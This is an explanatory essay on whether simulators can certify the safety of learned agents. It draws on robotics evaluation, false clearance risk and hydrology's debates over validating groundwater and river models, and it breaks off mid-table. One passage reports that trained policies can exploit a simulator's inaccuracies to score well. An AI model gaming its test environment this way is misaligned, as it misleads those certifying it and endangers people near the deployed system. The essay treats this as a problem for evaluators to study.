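# When a simulator can be trusted to certify the safety of an agent

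## What it means to certify an agent in a simulator

Engineers who build driving systems, robots and software assistants usually test them in simulation before letting them act in the world, and use the results to help decide whether to release them. For example, a company might train an agent to answer bank customers and move money between their accounts. The agent passes 10,000 tests in a mock bank with invented customers and balances, and a manager must then decide whether to connect it to the real bank. That decision depends on how often agents that pass in the mock bank fail with real accounts.

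Some designs would make this decision nearly automatic. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose a "simulation gate" for agents in banking, insurance and health care. An agent that passes at least 95% of its simulated scenarios goes into production, one that scores between 80% and 95% needs human approval, and the gate blocks anything lower. The design also sets a target for how many of the relevant regulations the scenarios must cover. But the decision depends only on the simulated pass rate and doesn't account for how agents that passed earlier performed in real use. Tuan and Sanyal rank simulation lowest of their five levels of rigour because it gives statistical coverage but no proof.

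### Simulators, learned agents and the case for simulation

A simulator is anything that stands in for the real environment during a test. It may be a physics engine, which uses equations to compute how bodies move and collide, or a physical trainer such as a replica cockpit. For an office agent, it may be a mock software environment with copies of the databases and tools the agent would use. Newer simulators are machine learning models. A video model can generate the frames that should follow from a camera image and a planned sequence of arm movements, and a language model can play the part of a customer.

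A learned agent chooses actions using a rule that comes from training rather than being written by hand. Roboticists call this rule, which turns observations into actions, a policy. Nobody can check a large policy by reading it. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) explains that techniques for proving properties of small neural networks from their weights generally do not scale to networks with millions or billions of parameters. Testers therefore treat the agent as a black box, feeding it situations and watching what it does. Each further test without a failure adds some confidence, but proving that no failure exists might take infinitely many tests.

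Such testing needs a great many trials, and real ones are slow and expensive. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 1,600 trials on real robots at Google DeepMind, run to check one learned simulator with eight versions of a policy and five basic tasks. Thousands of simulated robots can run at once, faster than real time. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) adds that simulated experiments are repeatable, which real ones never quite are. Some tests are too dangerous to run in the real world. Once a system is mature, important failures may also be so rare that months of ordinary use produce none.

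The US Department of Defense accepts this argument. Its manual *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) lets simulation supply results where scale, safety or the limits of testing rule out live trials. This means people most need a simulator in the situations where they have the fewest real observations to check it against.

### Three uses of simulation

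The least demanding use of a simulator is finding failures, which Corso and colleagues call falsification. The simulation f turns a sequence of disturbances x (a gust of wind, a swerving cyclist, a misleading request) into a sequence of events, and the tester searches for any x for which f(x) violates the safety requirement ψ. A fairly crude simulator will do, because the tester can check each failure by other means. Choromanski and colleagues generated video scenes that contained hazards and found that their policy, told to grab a red block quickly, moved the gripper into contact with a human hand. They then reproduced the behaviour with real props. If the failure had been an artefact of the video model, they would have lost only some time. A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret, because the dangerous situation may involve something that the simulator leaves out.

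Ranking candidate agents requires more of a simulator. Its scores can be wrong as long as they put the candidates in the right order. In the DeepMind trials, the simulated success rates were lower than the real ones but ranked the eight policies accurately. To measure ranking error, the team identified the rivals that the simulator placed on the wrong side of each policy, took the largest difference in real success rate between the policy and any of those rivals, and averaged these figures over all the policies. An error of zero means that the simulator reversed no pairs. The team also found a strong linear correlation between simulated and real scores, but correlation does not detect a consistent bias. A simulator that reported exactly half of every real success rate would correlate perfectly with reality. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey of such simulators, similarly concludes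 that predicted success rates do not always match real ones but do help to order policies.

Even a simulator's ranking of agents can be wrong if its errors favour one of them. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar agents may misrank one that visits new states or exploits a flaw in the simulator.

Certification needs the number itself. Corso and colleagues define the probability of failure as

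P_fail = E[ 1{ f(x) violates ψ } ],

where the term inside the brackets equals 1 for a run that breaks the requirement and 0 for any other, and the average runs over disturbances drawn with the frequencies of the real environment. Whoever certifies the agent compares this figure with a threshold. For the comparison to mean anything, the simulated world has to respond to the agent's actions as the real one would, and the disturbances have to turn up in the test as often as they do in life. A driving simulator that includes black ice a tenth as often as it occurs will understate the danger even if its model of ice is perfect. (With both conditions met, 10,000 clean runs would still only put an upper bound on the failure rate.)

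A pessimistic simulator like DeepMind's, which understates success on average, is not necessarily safe to certify with. It can show too many easy grasps failing and still show success for a grasp that would drop a real glass. Choromanski and colleagues report that contact with small objects remains hard to simulate.

### The vocabulary of checking a simulator

Military analysts, engineers and ecologists settled most of the terms for judging a simulator well before anyone tested learned agents in one.

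Verification checks that the program does what its designers meant it to do, so a simulator that correctly implements a wrong theory of friction passes. Validation compares the simulator with the world. In its current instruction on modelling, DoD (2024) defines it as determining how accurately a model represents the real world "from the perspective of the specific intended use". A claim that a simulator is "validated" is therefore incomplete unless it names a use. Sargent (1996), in *Verifying and Validating Simulation Models*, holds that a model may be valid under one set of conditions and invalid under another, and that its builders should decide what accuracy they need at the start or very early on.

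Calibration is a different activity, although people often confuse the two. *Testing ecological models* (Rykiel, 1996) describes it as adjusting a model's parameters and constants so that its output better matches a set of data. Climate scientists call it tuning.

Accreditation is an official decision that a simulator is acceptable for a stated purpose. In *Generalizing Concepts and Methods of Verification, Validation, and Accreditation*, a RAND study of military models, Davis (1992) argues that approval for a whole class of applications should always be provisional, because numerical details can make a model that served one study misleading in the next. Davis also wants validation to include a judgement of confidence, meaning how much one would bet on the model's predictions.

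The bank example therefore requires two approvals, one for the mock bank as a test and one for the agent that passed it. The first approval can rest on known equations and measurements when the simulator is a physics engine, but it is much less secure when the simulator is learned. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* that nobody should count a learned simulator's verdicts as evidence until the simulator itself has been accredited.

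The sim-to-real gap, finally, is the difference between how an agent behaves or scores in a simulator and in the real environment. Aljalbout and colleagues keep this apart from its causes. They use "reality gap" for the differences between the two environments, such as friction, sensor noise or a battery that sags under load, and "performance gap" for the difference in results,

G = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |,

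where J is the expected score of the policy π. Scoring can be at fault too. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a simulator that credits a robot with inserting a part because the part reached the right depth, when it would not hold in a real fixture.

### False clearance

For certification the most useful measure is narrower than any of these. A false clearance is a test that the agent passes in the simulator and fails in reality. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, who measured such cases in a smart home, define false clearance risk as a conditional probability:

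FCR = P( real failure | simulated pass ).

Estimating it takes paired trials, in which testers run the same scenario once in the simulator and once in reality. Suppose they do so for 1,000 deliberately hard scenarios, with these invented results:

| | Passes in reality | Fails in reality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulator | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Fails in simulator | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

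The simulator agrees with reality in 950 of 1,000 cases (95%) and detects 890 of the 930 real failures (about 96%). The overall pass rates are also close, at 10% in simulation and 7% in reality. Yet 40 of the 100 scenarios that the simulator cleared fail in reality, so the false clearance risk is 40%. This simulator would be excellent for finding failures but terrible for granting approvals, because its high agreement comes almost entirely from the 890 failures that both kinds of test detect.

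When an agent passes nearly every simulated test, its false clearance risk can be only slightly higher than the disagreement rate. Every false clearance is a disagreement, so the risk is at most the disagreement rate divided by the share of simulated tests that the agent passes. If the agent passes everything in simulation, as it did in the mock bank, the risk equals the disagreement rate. Agreement of 99% then means that about 100 of the 10,000 cleared scenarios would fail with real customers. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether a failure is a clumsy sentence or a transfer to the wrong account.

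Zhan and colleagues stress that a measured false clearance risk holds only for the scenarios, the property and the deployment that produced it. In the invented table, the real failure rate is 93%. If a different agent and set of scenarios had a real failure rate of 1%, and the simulator still cleared about 4% of real failures and 86% of real successes, the false clearance risk would drop from 40% to about 0.05%.

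That calculation is optimistic, however, because it assumes that the simulator would catch the same share of the failures that remain. If developers keep repairing an agent until it passes every simulated test, the simulator catches none of the real-world failures that remain in those scenarios.

### Why a match with past data may not carry over

Paired trials are scarce, and developers often defend a simulator by showing that it reproduces data they already have. Such a match is weak evidence if the same data went into calibration. Someone who adjusts friction and delay until a simulated arm traces the recorded path of a real one has shown that the simulator can fit that path, but a simulator with the wrong physics might fit it too. Many different parameter settings may fit one record about equally well (hydrologists call this equifinality) and still give different results for everything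 else. Davis makes a related distinction between descriptive and predictive validity, since a model can explain a battle convincingly afterwards even if it would have been useless for predicting it. The usual remedy is to hold some data back. Sargent recommends building the model with one part of the historical record and testing it on the rest, and DoD forbids validating a model with data that its makers used "to create, fit, or train it".

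Held-back data protect against overfitting to one record, but they do little if the agent will work in conditions that the whole record lacks. Rykiel's rule is that a change of context calls for a new validation, although the old one still stands for the old context. A simulator's validated envelope is the range of conditions in which someone has checked it against real data, and outside that range the user is extrapolating. Extrapolation can be reasonable where a well-established physical law covers the new region, and DoD's manual allows it provided that analysts understand the model's limitations and quantify the uncertainty. Learned simulators have no such law to justify extrapolation. Oefinger and colleagues point out that a video model trained on recordings of human drivers has learned only from the actions those drivers took, so its response to a manoeuvre that people rarely make is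 a guess, however realistic the images look. When they compared two driving models, the one with the better images followed commanded actions less well.

The last difficulty arises only with agents that learn. Training searches for whatever behaviour scores best in the simulator, so if an error in the contact model makes a careless grip hold, the search will tend to settle on careless grips. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies can perform very well in simulation by exploiting its inaccuracies and corner cases, which endangers the robot and anyone near it. A flaw that would rarely matter in a random sample of situations can then matter in most of the situations the agent brings about. Data collected before the agent existed will not reveal this, and neither will more tests in the same simulator, because the same error will make the careless grip hold there too.

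An agent trained in a simulator with errors can still work in the real world. Aljalbout and colleagues stress that successful transfer requires a policy that is robust to the differences between simulation and reality, not an exact copy of the world. They cite racing drones that learned with the help of simulation and went on to beat human champions, though it took real races to establish that they could.

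## Groundwater models compared with what later happened

Hydrologists argued for much of the 1980s and 1990s over whether anyone could validate a simulator, mainly because of nuclear waste. Several governments planned to bury it deep in rock and had to show that groundwater would not carry radioactive material back to the surface. Nordstrom (2012), in *Models, validation, and applied geochemistry*, recalls that a repository was supposed to keep people safe for at least 10,000 years, and preferably for 100,000 to a million. No experiment runs that long, so the safety case depended on models of water moving through rock. Critics asked how anyone knew the models were any good, and the agencies asked their consultants to validate them.

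In 1986 the US Department of Energy, which was studying a site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted assurance that the model was a correct representation of the system. Agencies also faced legal pressure to test their models. In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) cite a case in which a US appeals court held the government liable for setting power-plant emission limits with a model whose reliability it had made no effort to check. Oreskes and her colleagues agree that such models should be tested, but argue that no test could establish what the agencies wanted to claim.

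### Why agreement with data falls short of proof

A groundwater model typically divides an aquifer (a body of rock or sediment that holds water) into blocks and computes the flow between them. It relies on conservation of mass and Darcy's law, under which the flow is proportional to the slope of the water level and to how easily the rock lets water through. The modeller has to supply the properties of the rock, the rainfall that soaks in and the amount people pump out.

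Oreskes and colleagues use "verify" in its everyday sense of showing that something is true, which is stronger than the engineer's sense of checking the code. They argue that a statement can be verified in this sense only in a closed system, where the description leaves nothing out. They give the example "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but a visitor finds nobody at home because the speaker's mother has died. The statement described the speaker's plans honestly but left out events that could change them.

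Models of aquifers are always incomplete because modellers measure rock properties in small samples but need values for blocks that may be kilometres wide. Taking enough measurements to remove the doubt would mean drilling so many holes that the rock itself changed, or even mining out the whole region. The measurements also depend on assumptions, so when a prediction fails, it is often unclear whether the theory or one of these assumptions was wrong.

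A successful prediction raises a different problem, because more than one model can produce the same output. Take a strip of aquifer between two rivers, fed by rain at a steady rate R. If T measures how readily the aquifer transmits water, the water level h at position x obeys

T · d²h/dx² = −R,

so the water levels depend only on the ratio R/T. Doubling both the rainfall that soaks in and the ease of flow leaves the level in every well unchanged. But the water now moves twice as fast, and a contaminant reaches the river in half the time. A modeller who calibrated to well levels alone could choose either version and get a perfect fit. (This is a case of equifinality.) Errors can also cancel each other, so that a faulty model looks correct.

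Concluding that a model is correct because it fits the data well is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. If the model is correct, the wells will show the levels it predicts, but they could also show those levels if the model is wrong. In the earlier example, the visitor finds the speaker at home working on the paper and concludes that it must be raining, but the speaker might have stayed home in good weather because the paper was urgent.

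Oreskes and colleagues call agreement between a model and observations "confirmation", and hold that it makes the model more probable as the matching observations grow in number and variety. In the example of the two rivers, another hundred wells would add almost nothing, while one good measurement of the flow into the rivers would distinguish the two versions. But confirmation is always partial, and a model that fits the past may still fail later because small errors build up or the aquifer changes.

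They are also sceptical of holding data back for a later test, because the test usually goes badly and the modellers then adjust the parameters again, which turns the held-back data into calibration data. They conclude that models are most useful for guiding research and challenging accepted ideas, and they suspect that the same limits apply to many biological, economic and artificial intelligence models.

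The hydrologists Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992) had already made a similar case in *Ground-water models cannot be validated*. They treat a model as a scientific hypothesis, which people can test and refute but never prove. Using case histories from South Dakota, New Mexico and California, they argue that calibration does not produce a unique solution and that validation is "a futile objective". They wanted colleagues to write of "history matching" or "model testing" instead. In *Office of Ground Water Technical Memorandum No. 93.04* (1993), the US Geological Survey (USGS) told its staff to adopt these terms, but noted that changing terms does not alter how much confidence a model deserves.

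### What the post-audits found

Hydrologists had to wait until the forecast period was over to learn how often the models go wrong, because none of this reasoning shows it. They then compared the forecast with measurements, a check they call a post-audit.

Konikow (1986), in *Predictive accuracy of a ground-water model*, compared predictions for river basins in central Arizona with later measurements. An earlier modeller had calibrated a model to data from 1923 to 1964 and used it to predict how water levels would change over the next ten years. The predictions correlated poorly with the changes measured at 77 wells, and the predicted declines were much larger than the measured ones. The errors averaged 73 feet (about 22 metres), with a standard deviation of 47 feet (14 metres).

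The large error in the forecast of total pumping was enough to account for the average error in the water levels. But the pumping forecast was not most wrong in the places where the water levels were most wrong, so better pumping figures would probably have left much of the variation in the errors from place to place. Konikow suspected that the model was also less accurate because it treated a three-dimensional aquifer as two-dimensional and ignored the way land sinks as water is withdrawn. Hanson (1996), in *Postaudit of head and transmissivity estimates and ground-water flow models*, estimated that ignoring this sinking in a nearby Arizona valley could add errors of more than 40 feet to simulations running to 2025.

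The Arizona model therefore seems to have failed in two ways that also matter when testing an agent. Its inputs differed from the conditions that later occurred, and its response to those inputs was probably wrong too. Correcting only one of these errors leaves the other in place and can make the result worse, as an audit in Nebraska found.

The Nebraska forecast, made in 1965, covered the heavily irrigated Blue River basin. The simulator was an electrical circuit in which voltage stood for water level and current for flow. *Groundwater model of the Blue River basin, Nebraska* (Alley and Emery, 1986) compared the forecast for 1982 with measurements and found that the modellers had assumed too little pumping yet predicted too large a fall in water levels. The overall size of the predicted fall was still roughly right. The USGS's *Sustainability of Ground-Water Resources* attributes this rough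 agreement largely to luck, since using the true pumping figures would have made the forecast much worse.

The arithmetic is simple. If pumping takes a volume V of stored water from beneath an area A, the water level falls by about

V / (S · A),

where S, the storage coefficient, measures how much water the aquifer releases as its level drops. Halving both V and S gives the same answer. The modellers had set both too low, and the errors partly cancelled. Anyone who judged the model by its water levels alone might have passed it and then used it to plan for heavier pumping, where it would have done badly.

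The Blue River model also seems to have underestimated how much of the pumped water would otherwise have flowed in streams. It predicted too much harm to wells and too little to rivers, so a regulator who had approved it for predicting effects on one would have had no good reason to trust it on the other.

A third audit examined a model of salt in the groundwater along an 18-kilometre stretch of the Arkansas River valley in Colorado. Konikow and Bredehoeft had built the model themselves and calibrated it on a single year of data from 1971 and 1972. By February 1982, the salinity had departed from their predictions. *Recalibration and predictive reliability of a solute-transport model* (1986) describes how the model was repaired by re-examining unreliable input data and adding the movement of salt through the soil above the water table, which the first version had left out.

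USGS reports that auditors commonly find the calibration period too short to reveal how an aquifer behaves. Processes that hardly matter under light pumping can dominate under heavy pumping, and most of the Blue River basin had little pumping when the modellers calibrated their circuit. Even a long record isn't always enough. The Arizona modeller had four times as many years of data as the forecast covered.

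Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five post-audits in which none of the models had predicted the future accurately. Five failures would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 45% (at the usual 95% confidence level), even if the five models were a random sample of all groundwater models. They probably were not, since an old model is audited only if someone finds it interesting enough. "Accurately" also means little without a stated tolerance. An error of 73 feet would ruin a plan for shallow wells, but it might not change a decision about whether a region was using up its water.

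### When the basic picture is wrong

Some of these errors were in numbers, such as the pumping rate. Others were in the conceptual model, the modeller's basic picture of where the water comes from, where it goes and which processes matter. Bredehoeft (2005), in *The conceptualization model problem*, calls it a "surprise" when new data overturn that picture, and estimates from limited evidence that this happens in 20% to 30% of model analyses.

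The figure is rough. It could be too high, because cases in which experts were badly wrong are more memorable, or too low, because surprises go undiscovered at sites where nobody collects new data. Even half that rate would be uncomfortable for someone approving a waste repository based on one model.

Standard ways of expressing uncertainty do little to address a wrong conceptual model. A modeller may run a simulation thousands of times with different rock properties and report the range of results, but every run uses the same conceptual model. If water is leaking through a fault the modeller doesn't know about, every run will omit that fault. In a list of warnings that Nordstrom reprints, Bredehoeft points out that sampling parameters doesn't compensate for a wrong conceptual model, and that good calibration doesn't guarantee a right one. The 2005 paper offers two modest remedies, collecting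 as many kinds of data as possible and being ready to change one's mind. Bredehoeft also says that the problem doesn't make models unusable.

### The case for validating anyway

Ghislain de Marsily and two colleagues in France answered Konikow and Bredehoeft in the same year. Andréassian (2023), in *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models*, reviews the exchange and largely sides with the French group. De Marsily and his colleagues thought it pointless to invoke the philosophy of science against a groundwater model, because nobody seriously expects the conservation of mass to be refuted, and Darcy's law has held up in a huge number of cases. The geometry of a particular aquifer and its parameter values remain uncertain. Engineers can test those by predicting data not used in calibration, and each success adds to the "engineering confidence" that the group wanted, rather than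 certainty.

They could also have pointed out that every model fails the strict standard, so it can't help anyone choose between models. Oreskes and colleagues accept that nobody can verify a scientific hypothesis of any kind. By that standard, the calculations behind every bridge and aircraft are unverified too, yet people have good reason to cross bridges.

Most practitioners who defend validation use the word in a more limited sense. Rykiel, like many ecologists and hydrologists, considers a model valid if it meets stated performance requirements for its intended use. Andréassian quotes a version for hydrology by Refsgaard and Knudsen, who call a model of a particular site validated if its predictions outside the calibration period stay within acceptable limits. They add that nobody will ever be able to validate a general modelling system for all sites. A model could pass such a test even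 if it were based on a refuted theory, much as Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of planets.

Officials have to decide what to do with nuclear waste that already exists, and leaving it in surface stores also carries risks that somebody has to estimate. It makes sense to compare a model with whatever officials would use without it, because a model that is often wrong may still be worth using if the alternative is wrong more often. Nordstrom cites a proposal by Kirchner and colleagues to test models directly against other ways of making decisions, such as expert opinion.

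Oreskes and colleagues answer the argument from use by asking who decides what is acceptable. They describe a Sandia National Laboratories proposal that a repository model need only be adequate for showing compliance with federal regulations, and object that the regulations might themselves be inadequate. They also quote a hydrologist who suggests that one might have to relax a performance criterion if a model cannot meet it. Bokulich and Oreskes (2017), in *Models in the Geosciences*, add that many "validated" models have failed even in their intended use.

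This answer does not refute the definition, though it is persuasive about how institutions behave. If a regulator fixes the use and the tolerance before seeing the results, and the modeller then predicts data not used in calibration, a bad model can fail the test. Abuses arise when someone changes the tolerance afterwards, or when the people who run the test need it to succeed. Nordstrom doubts that a consultant with a large contract to validate a model would ever report that the task was impossible.

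The two sides disagreed less than the titles of their papers suggest. Konikow and Bredehoeft agreed that testing was worthwhile and objected mainly to the word "validated". In *Ground-water models* (Bredehoeft and Konikow, 1993) they wrote that the public takes it to mean correct, whatever caveats the modellers attach. Nordstrom found a consensus for dropping the word at a Department of Energy meeting about Yucca Mountain, held in Denver in July 1994. The most popular replacement was "confidence-building".

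### Lack of proof and evidence of unreliability

The 1994 argument shows that nobody can prove a groundwater model true. It cannot show that such models are unreliable, because it applies equally to good and bad ones. Even an excellent model of a well-studied aquifer is an open system, and inferring its truth from a good fit would be the same fallacy. Oreskes says explicitly in a later essay, *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*, that calling a model open does not mean calling it bad. The evidence of unreliability comes from the post-audits and the count of surprises, and it is much less clear-cut than the logical argument.

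Probability offers a way to combine the two. The odds that a model's basic picture is right change with each successful match according to

odds after = odds before × P(match | right) / P(match | wrong).

Suppose a modeller starts with odds of 3 to 1 that a model has the right picture of the aquifer, in line with Bredehoeft's count of about one surprise in four. The other figures here are invented. After calibration, a model with the right picture fits the past data 95% of the time, but one with the wrong picture still fits 80% of the time because the modeller keeps adjusting it to fit. A good fit therefore raises the probability that the picture is right from 75% to only 78%. If the modeller instead forecasts how the aquifer will respond to a new pumping scheme, and models with the right picture succeed 90% of the time and those with the wrong one 20%, a success raises the probability from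 75% to 93%. The successful forecast is much stronger evidence than the good fit because a wrong model would probably have failed the forecast.

This is also why the waste repository was so difficult to model reliably. Its designers could fit models to present-day data many times over, but the forecasts that mattered were for thousands of years in the future. The closest substitutes for data from that period were natural analogues, such as the uranium deposits at Alligator Rivers in northern Australia, where groundwater has been moving radioactive elements through rock for far longer than any experiment could last. Participants at the Denver meeting considered such studies valuable. They can show whether a model has left out a process that operates over such long periods, though the rock and water at Yucca Mountain are different.

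## River-flow models and the problem of many equally good calibrations

Hydrologists who forecast rivers can test their models far more easily than those who planned for nuclear waste could. Many rivers have gauges that record the flow every day, so a modeller may have decades of measurements and can check a new forecast within a week. Yet hydrologists still face the problem of the two rivers and the aquifer. Thousands of versions of a river model can match the same long record, and hydrologists have argued for more than thirty years about what to do with them.

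### How modellers calibrate a river model

A rainfall-runoff model computes the flow at a point on a river from the rain that falls on its catchment, the land that drains to that point. Most of these models treat the catchment as a few leaky buckets, called stores. Rain fills a soil store, some of it evaporates, and the rest drains to the river quickly or slowly. The parameters set how much each store holds and how fast it empties. As with the blocks of an aquifer, nobody can measure these parameters directly at the scale the model needs, so the modeller tries many combinations and keeps the one whose computed flows best match those measured at the gauge.

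The usual score is the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency,

NSE = 1 − Σ (Q_sim,t − Q_obs,t)² / Σ (Q_obs,t − Q_mean)²,

where Q_obs,t is the measured flow on day t, Q_sim,t is the model's flow and Q_mean is the average measured flow. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than giving the average every day scores 0. Suppose a river runs at 2, 4, 10 and 4 cubic metres per second over four days, and the model gives 3, 4, 8 and 4. The squared errors add up to 5 and the squared departures from the average to 36, so the efficiency is 0.86. The model has missed the flood peak by a fifth, yet a widely cited guideline rates anything above 0.75 as very good.

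A river-flow model can score well even when it doesn't conserve water. *HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) fitted two simple models to the same synthetic record of daily flow. One conserved water and had an efficiency of 0.97. The other sent 15% of its water to a sink that never appeared in its output, yet its efficiency was still 0.93.

### Two calibrations that fit one record

A model with only two parameters is enough to show how this happens. Let a be the share of rain that gets past the leaves of a forest to the ground, and b the share of that water that reaches the river:

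flow = a × b × rain.

In a month with 100 mm of rain, the gauge records 40 mm of flow (hydrologists express flow as a depth of water over the catchment). Both a = 0.5, b = 0.8 and a = 0.8, b = 0.5 give 40 mm. A longer record wouldn't distinguish the two pairs, because both turn 40% of any rainfall into flow.

Then someone fells part of the forest and a rises by 0.2. The first pair now gives 0.7 × 0.8 × 100 = 56 mm, and the second gives 1.0 × 0.5 × 100 = 50 mm. Anyone planning flood defences downstream needs to know which is right. They can't tell from the old record, but they could tell from the river's flow in the first wet month after the felling, or from a few rain gauges placed under the trees beforehand.

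The same thing happens in full-size models. *Equifinality and Flux Mapping* (Khatami, Peel and colleagues, 2019) describes how Ebel and Loague ran a detailed model of one small catchment from five different sets of starting and boundary conditions. All five runs reproduced the river flow tolerably well, with efficiencies between 0.66 and 0.82. But when Ebel and Loague compared the computed water pressure in the soil with measurements at three places, four of the five had negative efficiencies. The exception had scored 0.76 on flow, so a modeller looking only at river flow would not have picked it.

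Putting a neural network inside a physical model does not remove the ambiguity. *Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models* (2026) gives the example of a network trained to match total evaporation from land. That total combines water from leaves, from soil and from inside plants, and many splits among the three add up to the same total.

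### Keeping every calibration that fits

Keith Beven, a hydrologist at Lancaster University, brought the word equifinality into river modelling. Beven (2005), in *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis*, argues that any real catchment has many acceptable models that are hard to reject, and that all of them should count when judging how uncertain a prediction is. He considers this unavoidable, because even a model with perfect equations would have to work with faulty measurements of rain and flow. Others had treated it as a technical nuisance in the search for the one best model. Adding detail can make the problem worse, because each process added for realism brings more parameters to calibrate and so more ways to fit the same data, as Beven (2012) points out in *Causal models as multiple working hypotheses about environmental processes*.

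In 1992 Beven and Andrew Binley published a procedure for living with this, called Generalised Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation, or GLUE. The modeller works through five steps:

1. Choose a plausible range for each parameter and draw many thousands of parameter sets at random.
2. Run the model with each set and score the result against the record, for instance by its efficiency.
3. Reject every set that scores below some threshold.
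4. Give each surviving set a weight that grows with its score.
5. Run all the survivors under the conditions of interest and report the weighted range of their predictions.

In the forest example, every pair with a × b = 0.4 is kept. After the felling, the flow is (a + 0.2) × b × 100, which equals 40 + 20b. Since a cannot exceed 1 after the felling, b must lie between 0.5 and 1, and the flow between 50 and 60 mm. A modeller who had kept only the first pair would have reported 56 mm with no indication of uncertainty.

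Statisticians objected to GLUE's weights because an efficiency score is not a likelihood in the statistical sense, which is the probability of the data if the model were true. Nobody can therefore say how often the true flow should fall inside a GLUE range, and the range changes if the modeller picks another score or threshold. The method can also keep models that a formal analysis would find far less probable than the best one.

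Beven replied that formal methods get their probabilities by assuming that the model is correct and that the remaining errors behave like random errors of measurement. If the errors are independent from day to day and follow a bell curve, a model's likelihood is roughly proportional to

(σ²)^(−T/2),

where σ² is the variance of its errors and T is the number of days. Take ten years of daily data and two models whose error variances differ by 1%. The formula makes the better one about 77 million times as likely as the other. Few hydrologists would bet at those odds, since a different ten years might well reverse the order.

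This is a good reply to simple error models, but less so to elaborate ones that allow errors to persist from one day to the next, which give much less extreme odds. Beven's answer to those is that a flexible error model can absorb a fault in the hydrology and so conceal it. Even if that is right, the original objection to GLUE stands. An engineer who needs the probability that a flood will top a wall cannot read it off a GLUE range. (Beven allows formal likelihoods within GLUE where their assumptions hold.)

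GLUE's threshold can be set so that some models always pass, even if every model is bad. One early study that used a similar method, for example, found no clear break between good and bad models and kept the top 30%. According to Beven's *On hypothesis testing in hydrology*, formal statistics has the same problem, because a likelihood may be extremely small but is never zero.

### Limits fixed before the model runs

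Beven's remedy is to decide in advance how wrong a model may be. From what they know about errors in the rain and flow data, the modellers set a lower and an upper limit for each moment, and keep a parameter set only if

Q_min(t) < Q_sim(t) < Q_max(t) for every t.

These are called limits of acceptability. The test uses no score, so a good fit over a year can't offset a bad fit in one week, and every model may fail. In 1968 the geophysicist Press used a test of this kind on five million random models of the Earth's interior. Six of them passed, while the standard model of the day failed. Press then rejected three of the six as implausible.

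When every run fails, modellers are tempted to widen the limits. Beven describes a model of flow and phosphorus in a small catchment in Cumbria, north-west England. To accept even the best 1,001 of five million runs, the limits had to be 5.3 times as wide as the data errors justified.

*UPH Problem 20* (Beven, Page and colleagues, 2024) describes the fullest trial of the method, on the nearby River Kent. The team wanted a model that could later predict how far measures such as storing water on the flood plain would lower floods. They set the limits using runoff coefficients. A storm's runoff coefficient is the share of its rain that leaves by the river, so it should never exceed 1. In the Kent records it sometimes does, by a wide margin, either because the gauges missed rain or because the flow estimate was too high. For each storm, the team looked up similar storms in the record and used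 the spread of their coefficients to decide which flows a reasonable model might produce.

They then ran the model with 100,000 random parameter sets, and every one broke the limits somewhere, including some with efficiencies above 0.9. *On (in)validating environmental models. 2. Implementation of a Turing-like Test* (Beven, Lane and colleagues, 2022), an earlier account of the same work, reports how many sets passed when some time steps were allowed outside the limits. None passed with an allowance of 1%, one passed with 5%, and 498 passed with 10%. Some of the 498 badly overshot the largest floods, so an allowance that sounds small can still cover the hours that matter most.

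For the 2024 paper, the team relaxed the test to suit flood peaks. They allowed the model to be up to two hours early or late, ranked the time steps by flow, and required that above any given flow, down to 10 cubic metres per second, no more than 5% of steps fell outside the limits. This left 2,064 parameter sets, none with an efficiency above 0.9, because some of the highest-scoring runs did worse on the peaks. Most modellers would have chosen the calibration with the best score, which failed the test for floods.

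The team loosened the test after every parameter set had failed the strict version, a kind of adjustment that Oreskes and colleagues distrusted. In the team's defence, flood peaks were the stated purpose all along, and it reported every step. Parameter sets that pass a loosened test still need to be checked against new data. The 2022 paper reports such a check for a slightly different group of 3,249 sets, which had passed on the 26 highest peaks of the main period, including the record flood of December 2015. All 3,249 also passed on the two largest peaks of 2005, but only 118 were left after the fourth peak and none after the twelfth. On the floods of 2009, more than a thousand passed on the first fifteen peaks, but all of them failed on the sixteenth. The model seems usable for the biggest floods on this river but unreliable for ordinary high water.

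It isn't clear how much of the failure comes from the model. In the 2015 flood, more water came down the Kent than the recorded rain could account for, so a correct model ought to have underestimated the peak. Until the catchment has rain gauges on its highest ground, a rejection might be due to bad hydrology or bad rainfall data.

### Overfitting and Klemeš's four tests

Overfitting, a different fault from equifinality, occurs when calibration fits the accidents of one record, including its errors, and the model then does worse on new data. Beven gives an example from studies that let the calibration adjust the rainfall data too. Models often predict too little flow when rain returns after a long dry spell, so the calibration adds rain to those storms. This makes the model's soil too wet, so the calibration removes rain from later storms. The fit improves, but the adjustments may have little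 to do with errors in the rain gauges.

Reducing the number of acceptable models doesn't necessarily fix overfitting. *Beware of complexity bias* (2026) cites a study by Her and Seong, who calibrated models to several features of the flow at once, such as high, low and seasonal flows. This greatly reduced the number of equally good calibrations, but the models did no better on new data.

Modellers who hold data back can make the test easy or hard. Klemeš (1986), in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, thought that the test should be as hard as the job, and arranged four tests accordingly:

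| Test | Calibrate on | Test on | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-sample | Part of one river's record | The rest of that record | Same river, similar conditions |
| Proxy-basin | One river | Another river in the region | A river without a gauge |
| Differential split-sample | One river's wet years, for example | The same river's dry years | Same river, changed climate or land use |
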